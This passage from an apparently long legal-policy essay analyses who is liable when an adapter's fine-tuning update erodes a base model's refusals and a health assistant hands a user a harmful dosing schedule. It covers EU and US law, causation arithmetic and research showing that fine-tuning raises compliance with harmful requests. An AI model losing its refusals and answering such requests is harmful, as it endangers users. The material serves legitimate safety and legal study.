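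The answer is less certain for a company that gives its weights away to sell cloud services. It charges nothing for the model, and the recital on open-source software mentions only prices and personal data as signs of commercial supply. However, the directive covers products supplied free in the course of a commercial activity, and another recital gives sponsoring campaigns as an example. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted the same month, also treats software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform to earn money from other services. A court does not have to apply that definition under the directive, but the claimant would have the better argument.

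A licence that is free for small companies but charges large ones is the easiest of these cases, because the developer supplies the model for a price, even if most adapters never pay it. The licence also doesn't give everyone the same freedom to use the model, so the model may not be free and open-source software. Meta's Llama licences set no price but raise the same doubt about open-source status, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

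If the exclusion applies, the adapter is strictly liable for defects in the free component and the base developer is not. The user could still sue the base developer under national rules that require fault, such as Germany's negligence law, which continues to apply alongside the new rules.

### After someone changes the model

A company that *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into use, becomes a manufacturer itself. This rule matters more for the gyms than for the adapter, which is already the manufacturer of the health assistant because it develops the assistant and sells it under its own name.

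Where product safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, courts apply it. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, adds a new one or increases the risk. The gyms' update increased the risk, because the assistant refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. But if the adapter had foreseen this effect of its customers' training, the gyms could argue that their update was not a substantial modification, which may help them avoid strict liability.

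If the gyms do count as manufacturers, they have a defence when the defect relates to a part of the product that their modification did not affect. This defence works for a repaired bicycle whose old brakes fail, but it is hard to apply to a language model because fine-tuning can change every weight.

The base developer has three main defences:

- The defect probably did not exist when the developer placed the model on the market.
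- The assistant's defect is attributable to the assistant's design, or to instructions that the adapter gave the developer.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time.

The first two would help the developer with the 22 refusals that the adapter's update would have removed anyway, but they would help less with the eight that depended on the final window.

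The adapter can't defend itself by showing that the assistant refused 95 of 100 harmful requests at launch. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after launch, but this defense doesn't cover defects caused by a software update within its control, and this adapter wrote and released the update.

The directive's definition of control could expose developers of open models to liability for other people's modifications. A manufacturer has control over a modification if it "authorises or consents to" a third party making it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Under a literal reading, the base developer would have control over every third party's changes, so it could no longer argue that a defect arose later through someone else's substantial modification. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making an integration technically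 possible or by failing to prohibit it. But that passage concerns added components and services, and an open licence actively grants permission. A court would still have good reason to reject the literal reading, because a developer cannot see or undo the changes strangers make to their copies.

### Obtaining the training records

A claimant in a European court who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. In the running example, the user could seek the contents of the final window and any internal tests of how long refusals lasted.

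In its bill to adopt the directive, published by the Bundestag, the German government estimated that companies would receive about 1,000 disclosure requests a year and spend 40 minutes on each. A company would probably need more than 40 minutes to establish what went into the last 60 billion tokens of a model's training.

The disclosure order covers only evidence the defendant has. If the user sues the adapter alone, the adapter can hand over its tuning data and test results, but it never had the base developer's training records. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A user who wants those records may therefore need to sue the base developer too.

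The court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. One dangerous answer from a chatbot is less obviously a malfunction, since people know that chatbots make mistakes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

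Another presumption seems designed for cases about AI. If a claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal role after disclosure of evidence, for instance because of technical complexity, they only have to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system works internally.

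The presumption would help the user with the assistant, though experts can test the assistant directly. It would help more with the base model, because a clean comparison needs a second version with a different final window, which may not exist. But the presumption cannot settle how much durability people are entitled to expect from safety tuning.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that three had done so. Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania's in June 2026 and Croatia's in July. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

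The Bundestag has since passed Germany's new product liability law. The vote was due on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the law passed that week. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the rules would cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but three weeks later the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

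If a country is late putting the directive into national law, an injured person can be affected because one private party generally can't enforce a directive directly against another. An Austrian user hurt in January might have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as the Austrian law's wording allowed.

Some national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to set one level of protection. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, so a base developer sued there could not argue that nobody knew about final windows when it released its model. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from their proposed rules on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to use. The European Court of Justice may have to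 decide whether the directive permits that change.

### When the base developer is out of reach

Many widely used open-weight models come from China. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, were adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customize. The chairs were mainly concerned about security, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and warned that companies would need years to replace them.

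An injured person's more immediate problem is finding someone to sue. An American court needs jurisdiction over a foreign developer to hear the claim, and a free download may not establish it. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against an English manufacturer, even though the company had sold its machines through an American distributor. A claimant who wins may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

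The injured person's practical option is therefore to sue the American adapter. Courts have long accepted this as a reason for holding other sellers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan quotes a California decision in which the court asks whether a defendant may be the only member of the distribution chain whom the injured person can reasonably reach. An adapter that builds on a foreign model can expect to pay the whole claim and is unlikely to recover any of it from the base developer.

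If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the European directive lets the user claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the user can claim from a *fulfilment service provider*, a company that handles tasks such as storing, packing and dispatching goods. A distributor becomes liable only if the user asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or the distributor that supplied it, and it names neither within a month.

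These substitutes suit physical goods better than downloads. If a Chinese developer posts its weights on a public site, there may be no separate importer, and nobody packs or dispatches anything. There may be no authorised representative either, because the AI Act does not require a foreign developer of an open-source model to appoint one unless the model poses systemic risk. If the hosting site counted as a distributor, it could become liable, because naming a developer in China would not satisfy the directive. The site might reply that it is only an online platform. The directive treats a platform like a distributor only if consumers can make contracts with traders there and an average consumer would think that the product came from the platform itself or from a trader under its control.

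An adapter in the EU remains liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, so the user can seek compensation from the adapter as long as it can pay. If the adapter goes bankrupt and the base model came from an exempt university or an unreachable foreign company, the user may recover nothing under the directive. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for people in that position, preferably without public money, but the directive does not require them to.

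## Proving cause and dividing the loss

An injured user who has found a company able to pay must still prove that the company's wrongful conduct caused the injury. European courts may presume part of this, but American claimants normally have to prove all of it. If both the adapter and the base developer are liable, the court must also decide how much each pays.

### What counts as a cause

An injury can have several but-for causes, each necessary for it to happen, according to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* that the institute's members tentatively approved in 2002 and 2003. In the running example, the user would not have received the dosing schedule if the adapter had kept the old version of its assistant, so releasing the update was a but-for cause. The base developer's choice of final window may have been another.

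The comparison removes only the wrongful part of what a company did. Releasing a base model isn't wrongful in itself, so it isn't enough to show that without the model there would have been no health assistant and no injury. A user who complains about the final window must show what would have happened if the developer had finished training on a reasonable alternative.

The user must show this by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning it is more likely than not. The user has proved causation if the jury thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that the window caused the injury, but at 49 per cent the claim about the window fails completely.

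The base developer may also argue that someone else's later choice, an *intervening act*, broke the connection between the window and the injury. The adapter chose and released the update, and the user asked for the schedule and followed it. Courts generally ask whether the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites authorities from several countries for the rule that a defendant must be able to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens. In one of them, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy suffered burns when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unguarded manhole. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. Similarly, a base developer doesn't have to foresee a question about one slimming drug if it could foresee that an assistant with weakened refusals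 might give someone dangerous instructions.

A routine update is unlikely to break the causal connection, because developers release base models for others to train. The developer would have a much better argument if the adapter had deliberately removed the refusals. An adapter that saw the figure of 65 and released the update anyway falls between these cases. A court might assign it a larger share of the fault without excusing the developer. The user's request is a weak excuse for either company, because refusals exist to handle such requests.

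In California, neither company could defend itself simply by blaming the assistant. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the state's AB 316 law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Yao adds that even if a general type of failure is foreseeable, this does not settle how to divide the fault between several parties.

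### From lost refusals to a probability

Courts have faced a similar problem with toxic chemicals. A study may show that a chemical makes a disease more common, but nobody can tell which patients would have become ill anyway. If the disease is more than twice as common among exposed people as among others, the chemical causes more than half of the exposed group's cases. The American Law Institute's draft reports that courts generally let a jury infer from such a study that the chemical more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness.

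The same arithmetic works for the web and safety branches of the OLMo experiment. With *E* again standing for refusal erosion, the share of the web branch's loss that is attributable to its window is

*A* = (*E*(web) − *E*(safety)) / *E*(web)

This share is more than half whenever the web branch loses more than twice as many refusals as the safety branch. For the main preference update that Lu and colleagues tested, it is

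8.2 / 32.2 ≈ 25 per cent

For reinforcement learning on common divisors, it is

10.8 / 16.9 ≈ 64 per cent

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the same training history meets the more-likely-than-not standard after the reinforcement learning but not after the other update. The base developer chose neither update, yet it is in a worse legal position after the reinforcement learning, which removed only about half as many refusals from the web branch.

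The other comparisons do not settle the matter, because their results vary enough for each side's expert to find a favourable number. The share was 25 per cent for preferences based on human votes, 42 per cent for reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, and 58 per cent for the preference update on Pythia. The figure for the number puzzle is particularly uncertain, because the 7.7 points of protection had a standard deviation of 3.4 across runs. The share also depends on the test questions. In the Pythia models, it was 39 per cent on XSTest's unsafe prompts and 65 per cent on BeaverTails, while on AdvBench the safety branch lost no refusals.

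### What the calculation assumes

These percentages depend on treating safety text as the right alternative. If the alternative is stopping early, the web text caused no loss, because the model tuned without any extra window lost 5.6 points more than the web branch. The user must therefore show, as when proving a defect, that the developer should have used safety text.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant used to refuse the request that led to the injury. That is true in the running example, but a user may have no record of how the old version would have replied. The expert would then have to consider every harmful request that the updated model answers, including those it always answered. At the average refusal rates after fine-tuning, the web branch would answer about 27 per cent of harmful requests after the training on common divisors, and the safety branch about 18 per cent.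 The window's share of those answers is only about 35 per cent, so the result no longer meets the standard. Running the request through the old version would avoid this problem.

A third assumption is that the experiment resembles the product. Under the American Law Institute's draft, the weight of a group study depends on whether the patient resembled the study's subjects in dose, exposure to other causes and personal characteristics. For a base model, the dose is the size of the window relative to the rest of training, the other causes include the adapter's tuning data, and the characteristics include the model's size. The health assistant may differ from Lu and colleagues' models in all these respects. Because the protection almost disappeared in their fully trained model, nobody could properly apply the 25 or 64 per cent figure to a fully trained commercial model.

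Finally, the figures count refusals, not injuries, so they can't show how often the window changed a harmless conversation into a dangerous one.

### One request, not an average

Averages alone could not settle the user's claim, even if they came from a perfectly matched experiment. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American federal judges, distinguishes *general causation*, whether something can cause a disease, from the cause of one person's illness. Group studies address general causation. The manual has since been revised, and the law firm Dechert expects courts to consult the December 2025 edition when deciding whether to admit expert testimony.

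The average difference between two versions is not enough to establish how many lost refusals the window made the difference for. In the running example, the assistant lost 30 refusals and the version with the alternative window lost 22, a difference of eight. If those 22 were all among the same 30 requests, the window made the difference for eight of the 30, or about 27 per cent. If the two versions lost refusals to entirely different requests, the alternative version would have refused all 30 and answered 22 others, and the window would have made the difference for all 30. The share could therefore be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent.

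For the training on common divisors, the possible range is 64 to 100 per cent, so that result would meet the standard however much the two sets of requests overlapped. For the preference update, the range is 25 to 100 per cent, so that result may or may not meet it. In its draft, the American Law Institute warns courts against requiring every claimant to show a doubled risk, because evidence about the individual may make causation more or less likely than average.

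The best evidence would come from giving the user's own request to a matched model. To build one, an expert would take the base model as it was just before the final window, train it on the alternative text, and repeat the adapter's safety tuning and update. The expert would then submit the user's whole conversation to both the original and the matched model, with the same hidden instructions and settings. Lu and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next token, but a commercial assistant usually chooses with some randomness, so the expert should submit the conversation many times. Training also involves chance, so it would be better to train several copies of each model.

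Suppose the actual assistant gives the dosing schedule in 90 of 100 attempts. If the matched version gives it in 20, the window accounts for 70 of the 90 harmful answers, or 78 per cent. If the matched version gives it in 80, the window accounts for only 10, or 11 per cent. Either result is compatible with the same average over a test set. These percentages are still probabilities, but they concern the request that led to the injury.

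### Who has the checkpoints

Nobody can build the matched model from the released weights alone, because the final window has already shaped them. The expert needs a *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during training) from just before that window began. The base developer has that copy, if anyone does, along with the window's text and the training settings. The adapter has its tuning examples, the versions before and after the update, and perhaps the user's conversation. If the gyms ran the update, they have the customer conversations they used.

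Lu and colleagues could run their experiment because the Allen Institute publishes partly trained versions of its models. To get the checkpoint from a more secretive developer, the user would need a court order, and the developer might have deleted it long before anyone complained. If the window made up 1 per cent of training, repeating it would take about 1 per cent of the original pretraining computation, a modest expense for the developer but a large one for most injured people.

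A cheaper method may eventually help. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would have behaved if one stage of its training had not happened. For a stage *S* and a test example *x*, they define the stage's effect as

effect of *S* = *g*(*x*, final model) − *g*(*x*, final model without *S*)

where *g* is a measure of performance, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They follow the effect of each weight change through the later steps of training and approximate the result, so they do not have to retrain the model. When they did retrain models to check, the correlation with their estimates was between 0.86 and 0.98 for the three stages of a language model trained to detect toxic comments. For a model that classified photographs of faces, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.84.

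The method is most reliable for late stages of training, so it suits a final window. But it requires detailed records from the training run, and Zhang and colleagues call its use on large models an open question. It also estimates what would have happened without a stage, whereas the user needs to know what would have happened if that stage had used different text. In the OLMo experiment, these two comparisons gave opposite results.

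American law can sometimes help a claimant who cannot get this evidence. Under the American Law Institute's draft, the burden of proof shifts to the defendants if the claimant sues everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, but cannot reasonably prove which one. The user would first have to show that both companies acted wrongfully, and missing records do not make an ordinary final window wrongful.

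### Why causal shares do not divide the bill

The percentage of lost refusals attributable to the base developer's window should not automatically set the percentage of the loss the developer pays, because causal shares can add up to more than 100 per cent when several causes work together. An article on the PBS website illustrates this with charts by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. In the running example, all 30 lost refusals would have survived without the update, and eight of them would also have survived with a different window. The update's share is therefore 100 per cent and the window's is 27 per cent. The eight refusals count towards both shares because they were lost only through the combination of the two causes.

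Courts instead divide the loss among the people who did something wrong, normally by percentages of fault that the jury chooses, and an innocent cause gets no percentage. The American Law Institute's draft gives the example of a smoker with lung cancer who worked with asbestos. Asbestos multiplied his risk by five, smoking by 12, and the two together by 60. If he proves his claim and nobody argues that the smoking was negligent, the asbestos supplier is liable for the whole loss. By the same reasoning, an adapter that carelessly skipped its tests could have to pay for the whole injury if the base developer's ordinary window was neither defective nor the result of carelessness.

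### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose both companies are at fault and the user's injury costs $1 million. The jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the adapter for releasing the update untested, 20 per cent to the base developer for withholding poor test results, and 10 per cent to the user for taking an unapproved drug without asking a doctor.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain the main American rules for cases where the user is partly at fault. Under *comparative negligence*, which the example assumes, the court deducts the user's 10 per cent, so the user can collect $900,000. Under *contributory negligence*, an older rule, any fault by the user bars the whole claim.

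*Joint and several liability* lets the user collect the whole $900,000 from either company. A company that pays more than its share can seek *contribution* from the other, so a base developer that pays everything can claim $700,000 from the adapter. Under *proportionate liability*, the user can collect only $200,000 from the developer and must pursue the adapter for the rest. Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with most of the fault, often 51 per cent or more.

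As long as both companies can pay, these rules all lead to the same final division. They differ when the adapter is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the base developer pays the full $900,000, and its right to contribution is worthless. Under proportionate liability, the developer still pays $200,000, and the user cannot recover the other $700,000.

Other courts and statutes divide the missing share among everyone else who was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1983 California decision, *Ambriz v. Kress*, in which a driver who was 20 per cent at fault absorbed two-thirds of an insolvent defendant's share, and a defendant who was 10 per cent at fault absorbed the remaining third. In the running example, the base developer has twice the user's fault, so it would bear about $467,000 of the adapter's $700,000 and the user would bear about $233,000.

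The companies can also agree on a different division between themselves. In an *indemnity* agreement, one promises to cover the other's liability. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars, in the order developer / adapter / user. The user's figure is the uncompensated part of the loss.

| Rule | Adapter can pay | Adapter is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, with contribution | 200 / 700 / 100 | 900 / 0 / 100 |
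| Proportionate liability | 200 / 700 / 100 | 200 / 0 / 800 |
| Joint and several liability only from 51 per cent fault | 200 / 700 / 100 | 200 / 0 / 800 |
| Missing share divided by fault | 200 / 700 / 100 | 667 / 0 / 333 |
| Joint and several, adapter indemnifies developer | 0 / 900 / 100 | 900 / 0 / 100 |
| Joint and several, developer indemnifies adapter | 900 / 0 / 100 | 900 / 0 / 100 |

A small adapter's promise to indemnify the base developer protects the developer only while the adapter has money or insurance. It doesn't reduce what the user can claim. If the adapter downloaded the model anonymously, normally neither side has promised to indemnify the other.

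Which rule applies depends on the jurisdiction and the type of claim. The new European directive uses joint and several liability, so the developer would bear the risk that the adapter goes bankrupt. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company that supplied a defective software component. Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's 2026 law divides liability by relative fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination claims about automated decisions, but the user's injury here does not involve discrimination.

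### The adapter's own losses

American courts usually leave losses like the adapter's lost customers and retraining costs to contract law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that companies chartering oil tankers could not use tort law to recover repair costs or lost income when the ships' faulty turbines had damaged only themselves. It was a maritime case, but many state courts apply a similar rule.

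The main reason tort law treats financial losses differently from bodily injury is that businesses can negotiate over this risk in advance. An adapter can pay more for a model with a warranty, accept a cheaper one without a warranty, or buy insurance. If it could recover the same losses in tort, it would get the benefit of a warranty it hadn't paid for. Financial losses also spread widely. A popular base model might cost thousands of adapters some business, and their customers and suppliers could lose money too. A person who suffers bodily injury usually had no chance to bargain with the developer.

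Nguyen and colleagues similarly would mainly let contracts divide responsibility between an AI developer and a separate deployer, arguing that two corporations are well placed to negotiate it. This is convincing for a paid partnership but much less so for an open-weight download, where the adapter gets the developer's standard licence and cannot negotiate its terms.

An adapter that has paid an injured user more than its share can seek contribution from the base developer. That claim is for part of the cost of a bodily injury, not for the adapter's own business losses. But the adapter must show that the developer was also liable to the user, so it faces all the user's difficulties in proving a defect and its cause.

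### Who should bear most of the loss

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal web publishing system, argues that the people who controlled the relevant choice should answer for it. Model developers control training and release, product builders control deployment, and users control deliberate misuse. He supports open weights and wants each group to have its own obligations. By his principle, the base developer in the running example would answer for the final window and for what the model card leaves out, and the adapter would answer for the update and the missing test.

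The principle identifies who should answer for each choice, but it doesn't set each party's percentage of the loss. Control without knowledge is also not enough to make a party responsible. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes models of responsibility that require both. In the negligence version, a responsible party must have caused the damage and been able to understand and avoid its reasonably foreseeable consequences. A base developer that chose ordinary web text in 2025 had complete control of the final window but little reason to expect that choice to affect refusals.

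Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would also divide responsibility among everyone involved, but according to their intentions. He traces an AI system's output to the decisions of the people who set its objective, trained it, deployed it and used it. The more specifically someone's decision aimed at the output, the larger their share should be, and people also answer for risks they should have known about. A developer that selected text without thinking about refusals would probably get a small share, and one that knew refusals would wear off quickly a larger one.

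Hilbert recognizes that it is hard to prove each company's contribution when one supplies the data, another trains the base model, a third tunes it and a fourth deploys it. He suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted land, which he describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the checkpoints. His other examples include the American vaccine compensation fund, which collects a tax on every dose and makes about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay the user without resolving the argument over eight refusals, but someone would still have to decide how much each developer and adapter contributes.

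Others focus on the company that changed the model. Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls it *capability reconfiguration*, because it changes what a model will do, how risky it is and which uses it suits. The proposal has five parts:

- Liability depends on a party's ability to control the change.
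- The duty of care lasts throughout the fine-tuning process and adapts to it.
- Separate rules cover liability for data.
- An objective test determines which new capabilities the fine-tuner should have foreseen.
- Fine-tuners must disclose risks and keep records.

Zhang also identifies four risks of fine-tuning: biases can compound, capabilities can spill over into other areas, models can be put to unsuitable uses, and responsibility can become fragmented. The proposal handles the adapter's decision to run an update without testing refusals well, and its records would help an expert repeat the work. It handles hidden differences between base models less well, because an adapter can control its own update but may be unable to see why one model reacts worse to it than another.

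The investment firm a16z also emphasizes users, arguing in *a guide to crafting a liability regime* that existing law already covers people who use AI negligently or unlawfully. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in who is held liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026) takes more account of the underlying model. Under its draft product liability law for American states, whether a model counts as "frontier" would depend on what it can do, regardless of whether that ability comes from the original design or later fine-tuning. A developer could then not avoid the label just because a dangerous ability appeared only after someone else fine-tuned the model.

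The evidence on final windows supports dividing responsibility more than assigning it all to one party. In the running example, the adapter's update accounts for most of the loss, and the adapter could have stopped the release with a simple test. That justifies a larger share for the adapter if the base developer didn't know about the weakness. The case for giving the developer a large share is much stronger if it had measured the weakness and concealed it, since no one else could have warned the adapter.

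### What mock jurors did with the blame

Jurors may not follow any of these theories. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people gave an AI system's developer a strong causal role, which reduced the role they gave the human user. When the researchers described the system as two parts, a language model and a tool that acted on its output, people saw the tool as the more important cause. If jurors view the health assistant the same way, they may see the adapter's product as a more important cause than the base model inside it.

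In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens to the blame people place on an AI. They recruited 199 American participants online and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the third, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they answered.

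Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable answers. Once the AI was no longer an option, at least part of its blame moved to someone other than the deployer in 71 of those 97 answers: to the victim in 23, to the user in 31 and to both in 17.

Some of that shift was just arithmetic, because removing one party makes everyone else's percentage larger. One participant had given the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the participant gave the other three 12, 47 and 41 per cent, almost exactly the same proportions as before. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted the cases in which the victim or user gained more than this rescaling would explain, and found 26 among the 95 answers where they could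 make the calculation (27 per cent).

The weight-loss story suggests that the user in the running example could bear much of the loss. In the story, a man with a history of kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system. When participants could not blame the AI, they gave him an average of 64 per cent of the fault, although the researchers had written the story to suggest about 50. With that much fault, the user in the running example would recover about $360,000 of a $1 million loss under ordinary comparative negligence, and nothing in a state that bars claimants who are at least half at fault. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI in the story had recommended seeing a doctor and the researchers had written the story so that the deployer played no causal role.

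Participants rarely changed their findings to get around the legal rules. In the groups that learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they moved findings in the victim's favour by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. Participants who crossed a cut-off generally gave new factual reasons or no reason. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to 51 per cent, exactly the share needed to make the deployer liable for the whole loss. This participant assumed that the deployer had promised to keep data safe, which the story did not mention.

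Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could impose joint and several liability on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, with little risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. This conclusion needs some caution because the participants answered alone online, while real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. The stories also had no separate base developer, so the study does not show how jurors would divide blame between a base developer and an adapter. Even the proposed law might not cover a developer that only released the weights, since it neither deployed nor used the health assistant.

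## What liability does to investment in safety-robust base models

The damages a company expects to pay can affect what it builds, long before anyone is hurt and a court divides the loss. A good liability rule would therefore divide losses fairly and also give developers a reason to build *safety-robust base models*, on which safety tuning survives ordinary later training better than it does on comparable models. How much any rule can achieve depends on whether developers know how to build such models and how much doing so costs.

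### What developers can build, and what it costs

Lu and colleagues found that the benefit of finishing pretraining on safety text almost disappeared in a fully trained model. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model its values while it was still learning language. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for the future assistant. Guided by this constitution, a second language model read pretraining documents and inserted short first-person comments on them.

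The comments went into every document that a classifier rated harmful and into an equal amount of harmless text. That came to 51.4 million documents, about 10 per cent of the total. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made the training data only about 0.55 per cent longer. The developer also has to pay to run the second model, which processed up to 55 billion tokens in this experiment.

Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They trained one on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the last stage, one in both ways, and others without the comments. After identical fine-tuning, all the models trained on comments were better at resisting *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around refusals), including the one trained on them only in the last stage. On moral dilemmas outside the training material, only early comments helped. The model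 trained on them throughout chose the risky action about 19 points less often than the one trained on them late. The gap was about 4 points between two smaller models with a fifth as much training data, so this benefit may grow with scale.

The protection for refusals did not last when the researchers trained the finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. They sampled five replies to each harmful request. Before this training, at least one of the five complied for about 2 per cent of requests. Afterwards the figure was between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model, and early comments gave no clear protection. But when they mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, the figure stayed at about 2 per cent for every model, including those with ordinary pretraining.

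That result helps base developers in an argument about who could most easily have prevented the harm. The adapter in the running example already has its safety examples and could have mixed some into its update with little effort. The gyms could have done so only if the adapter had given them the examples. The comparison is imperfect because the chemistry training was ordinary fine-tuning, while the adapter ran a preference update, and nobody in this study tested the remedy on that kind of update.

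The method also depends on which fine-tuning examples the adapter uses. Most of the improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the examples expressed the same character as the comments, and not when they gave ordinary answers to the same requests. A developer could therefore pay for this kind of pretraining, and an adapter could lose most of the benefit by using a standard tuning set, unless the developer published matching examples.

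Li and colleagues used simpler insertions. They split pretraining text into segments of about 100 words, and a small classifier added a label of safe or unsafe after each one. A model trained on this text learned to check its own answers as it wrote them. It complied with almost no harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics, and with 7 per cent after fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples. A conventionally trained model complied with more than 75 per cent after the same harmful fine-tuning.

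Those figures depend on the developer controlling the fine-tuning, as a company does when customers tune a model on its servers. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each answer with a safety check. Without these measures, the model complied with 20.75 per cent of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. An open-weight developer can recommend the measures but can't make downstream users apply them.

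Li and colleagues also tested whether removing dangerous text from the training data would be enough. They trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects, in which asking how to cause a harmful effect counted as an unsafe request. When they removed all the text that answered such requests, the model still complied with 43.2 per cent of them after harmless fine-tuning, because it could work out the answers from the remaining text. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly solved that problem but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 per cent. A claimant who proposes cleaner training data as a reasonable alternative design would have to address both results.

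A third approach is to introduce some of the material early in training. Minder and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues' *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, from which they took their chemistry test, as evidence that early exposure helps a model resist later fine-tuning. A developer could try this with sample refusals. However, the early comments did not protect refusals against the chemistry training, so evidence that a skill lasts doesn't show that refusals will.

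None of these methods looks expensive compared with pretraining. A developer can't be confident that any of them will work on its model after someone else has tuned it, which is a larger problem than cost. A law that prescribed one method could therefore waste money, while a rule based on how much a model's refusals measurably weaken after tuning would leave developers free to find a method that works.

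### When two companies invest in turn

Neither company would use even a cheap and reliable method if each expected the other to do the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this problem in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They model it as a game between a *generalist*, which builds a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it, corresponding to the base developer and the adapter.

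The generalist invests first. The specialist sees what it has received and adds to it, and the two share the revenue from the finished product. The full game covers both performance and safety, but a version with safety alone shows the main effect. Let *g* be the level of safety after the generalist's work and *b* the level in the finished product. If revenue equals *b*, the companies split it equally, and costs rise with the square of what each adds, their profits are

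generalist: *b*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *g*)²

Each company receives half of the revenue from any safety it adds. Its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where that cost reaches one half. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

A regulator can change this by setting a floor, which is a minimum level of safety for the model that the generalist supplies, for the finished product, or for both. The same formulas give these results:

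| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
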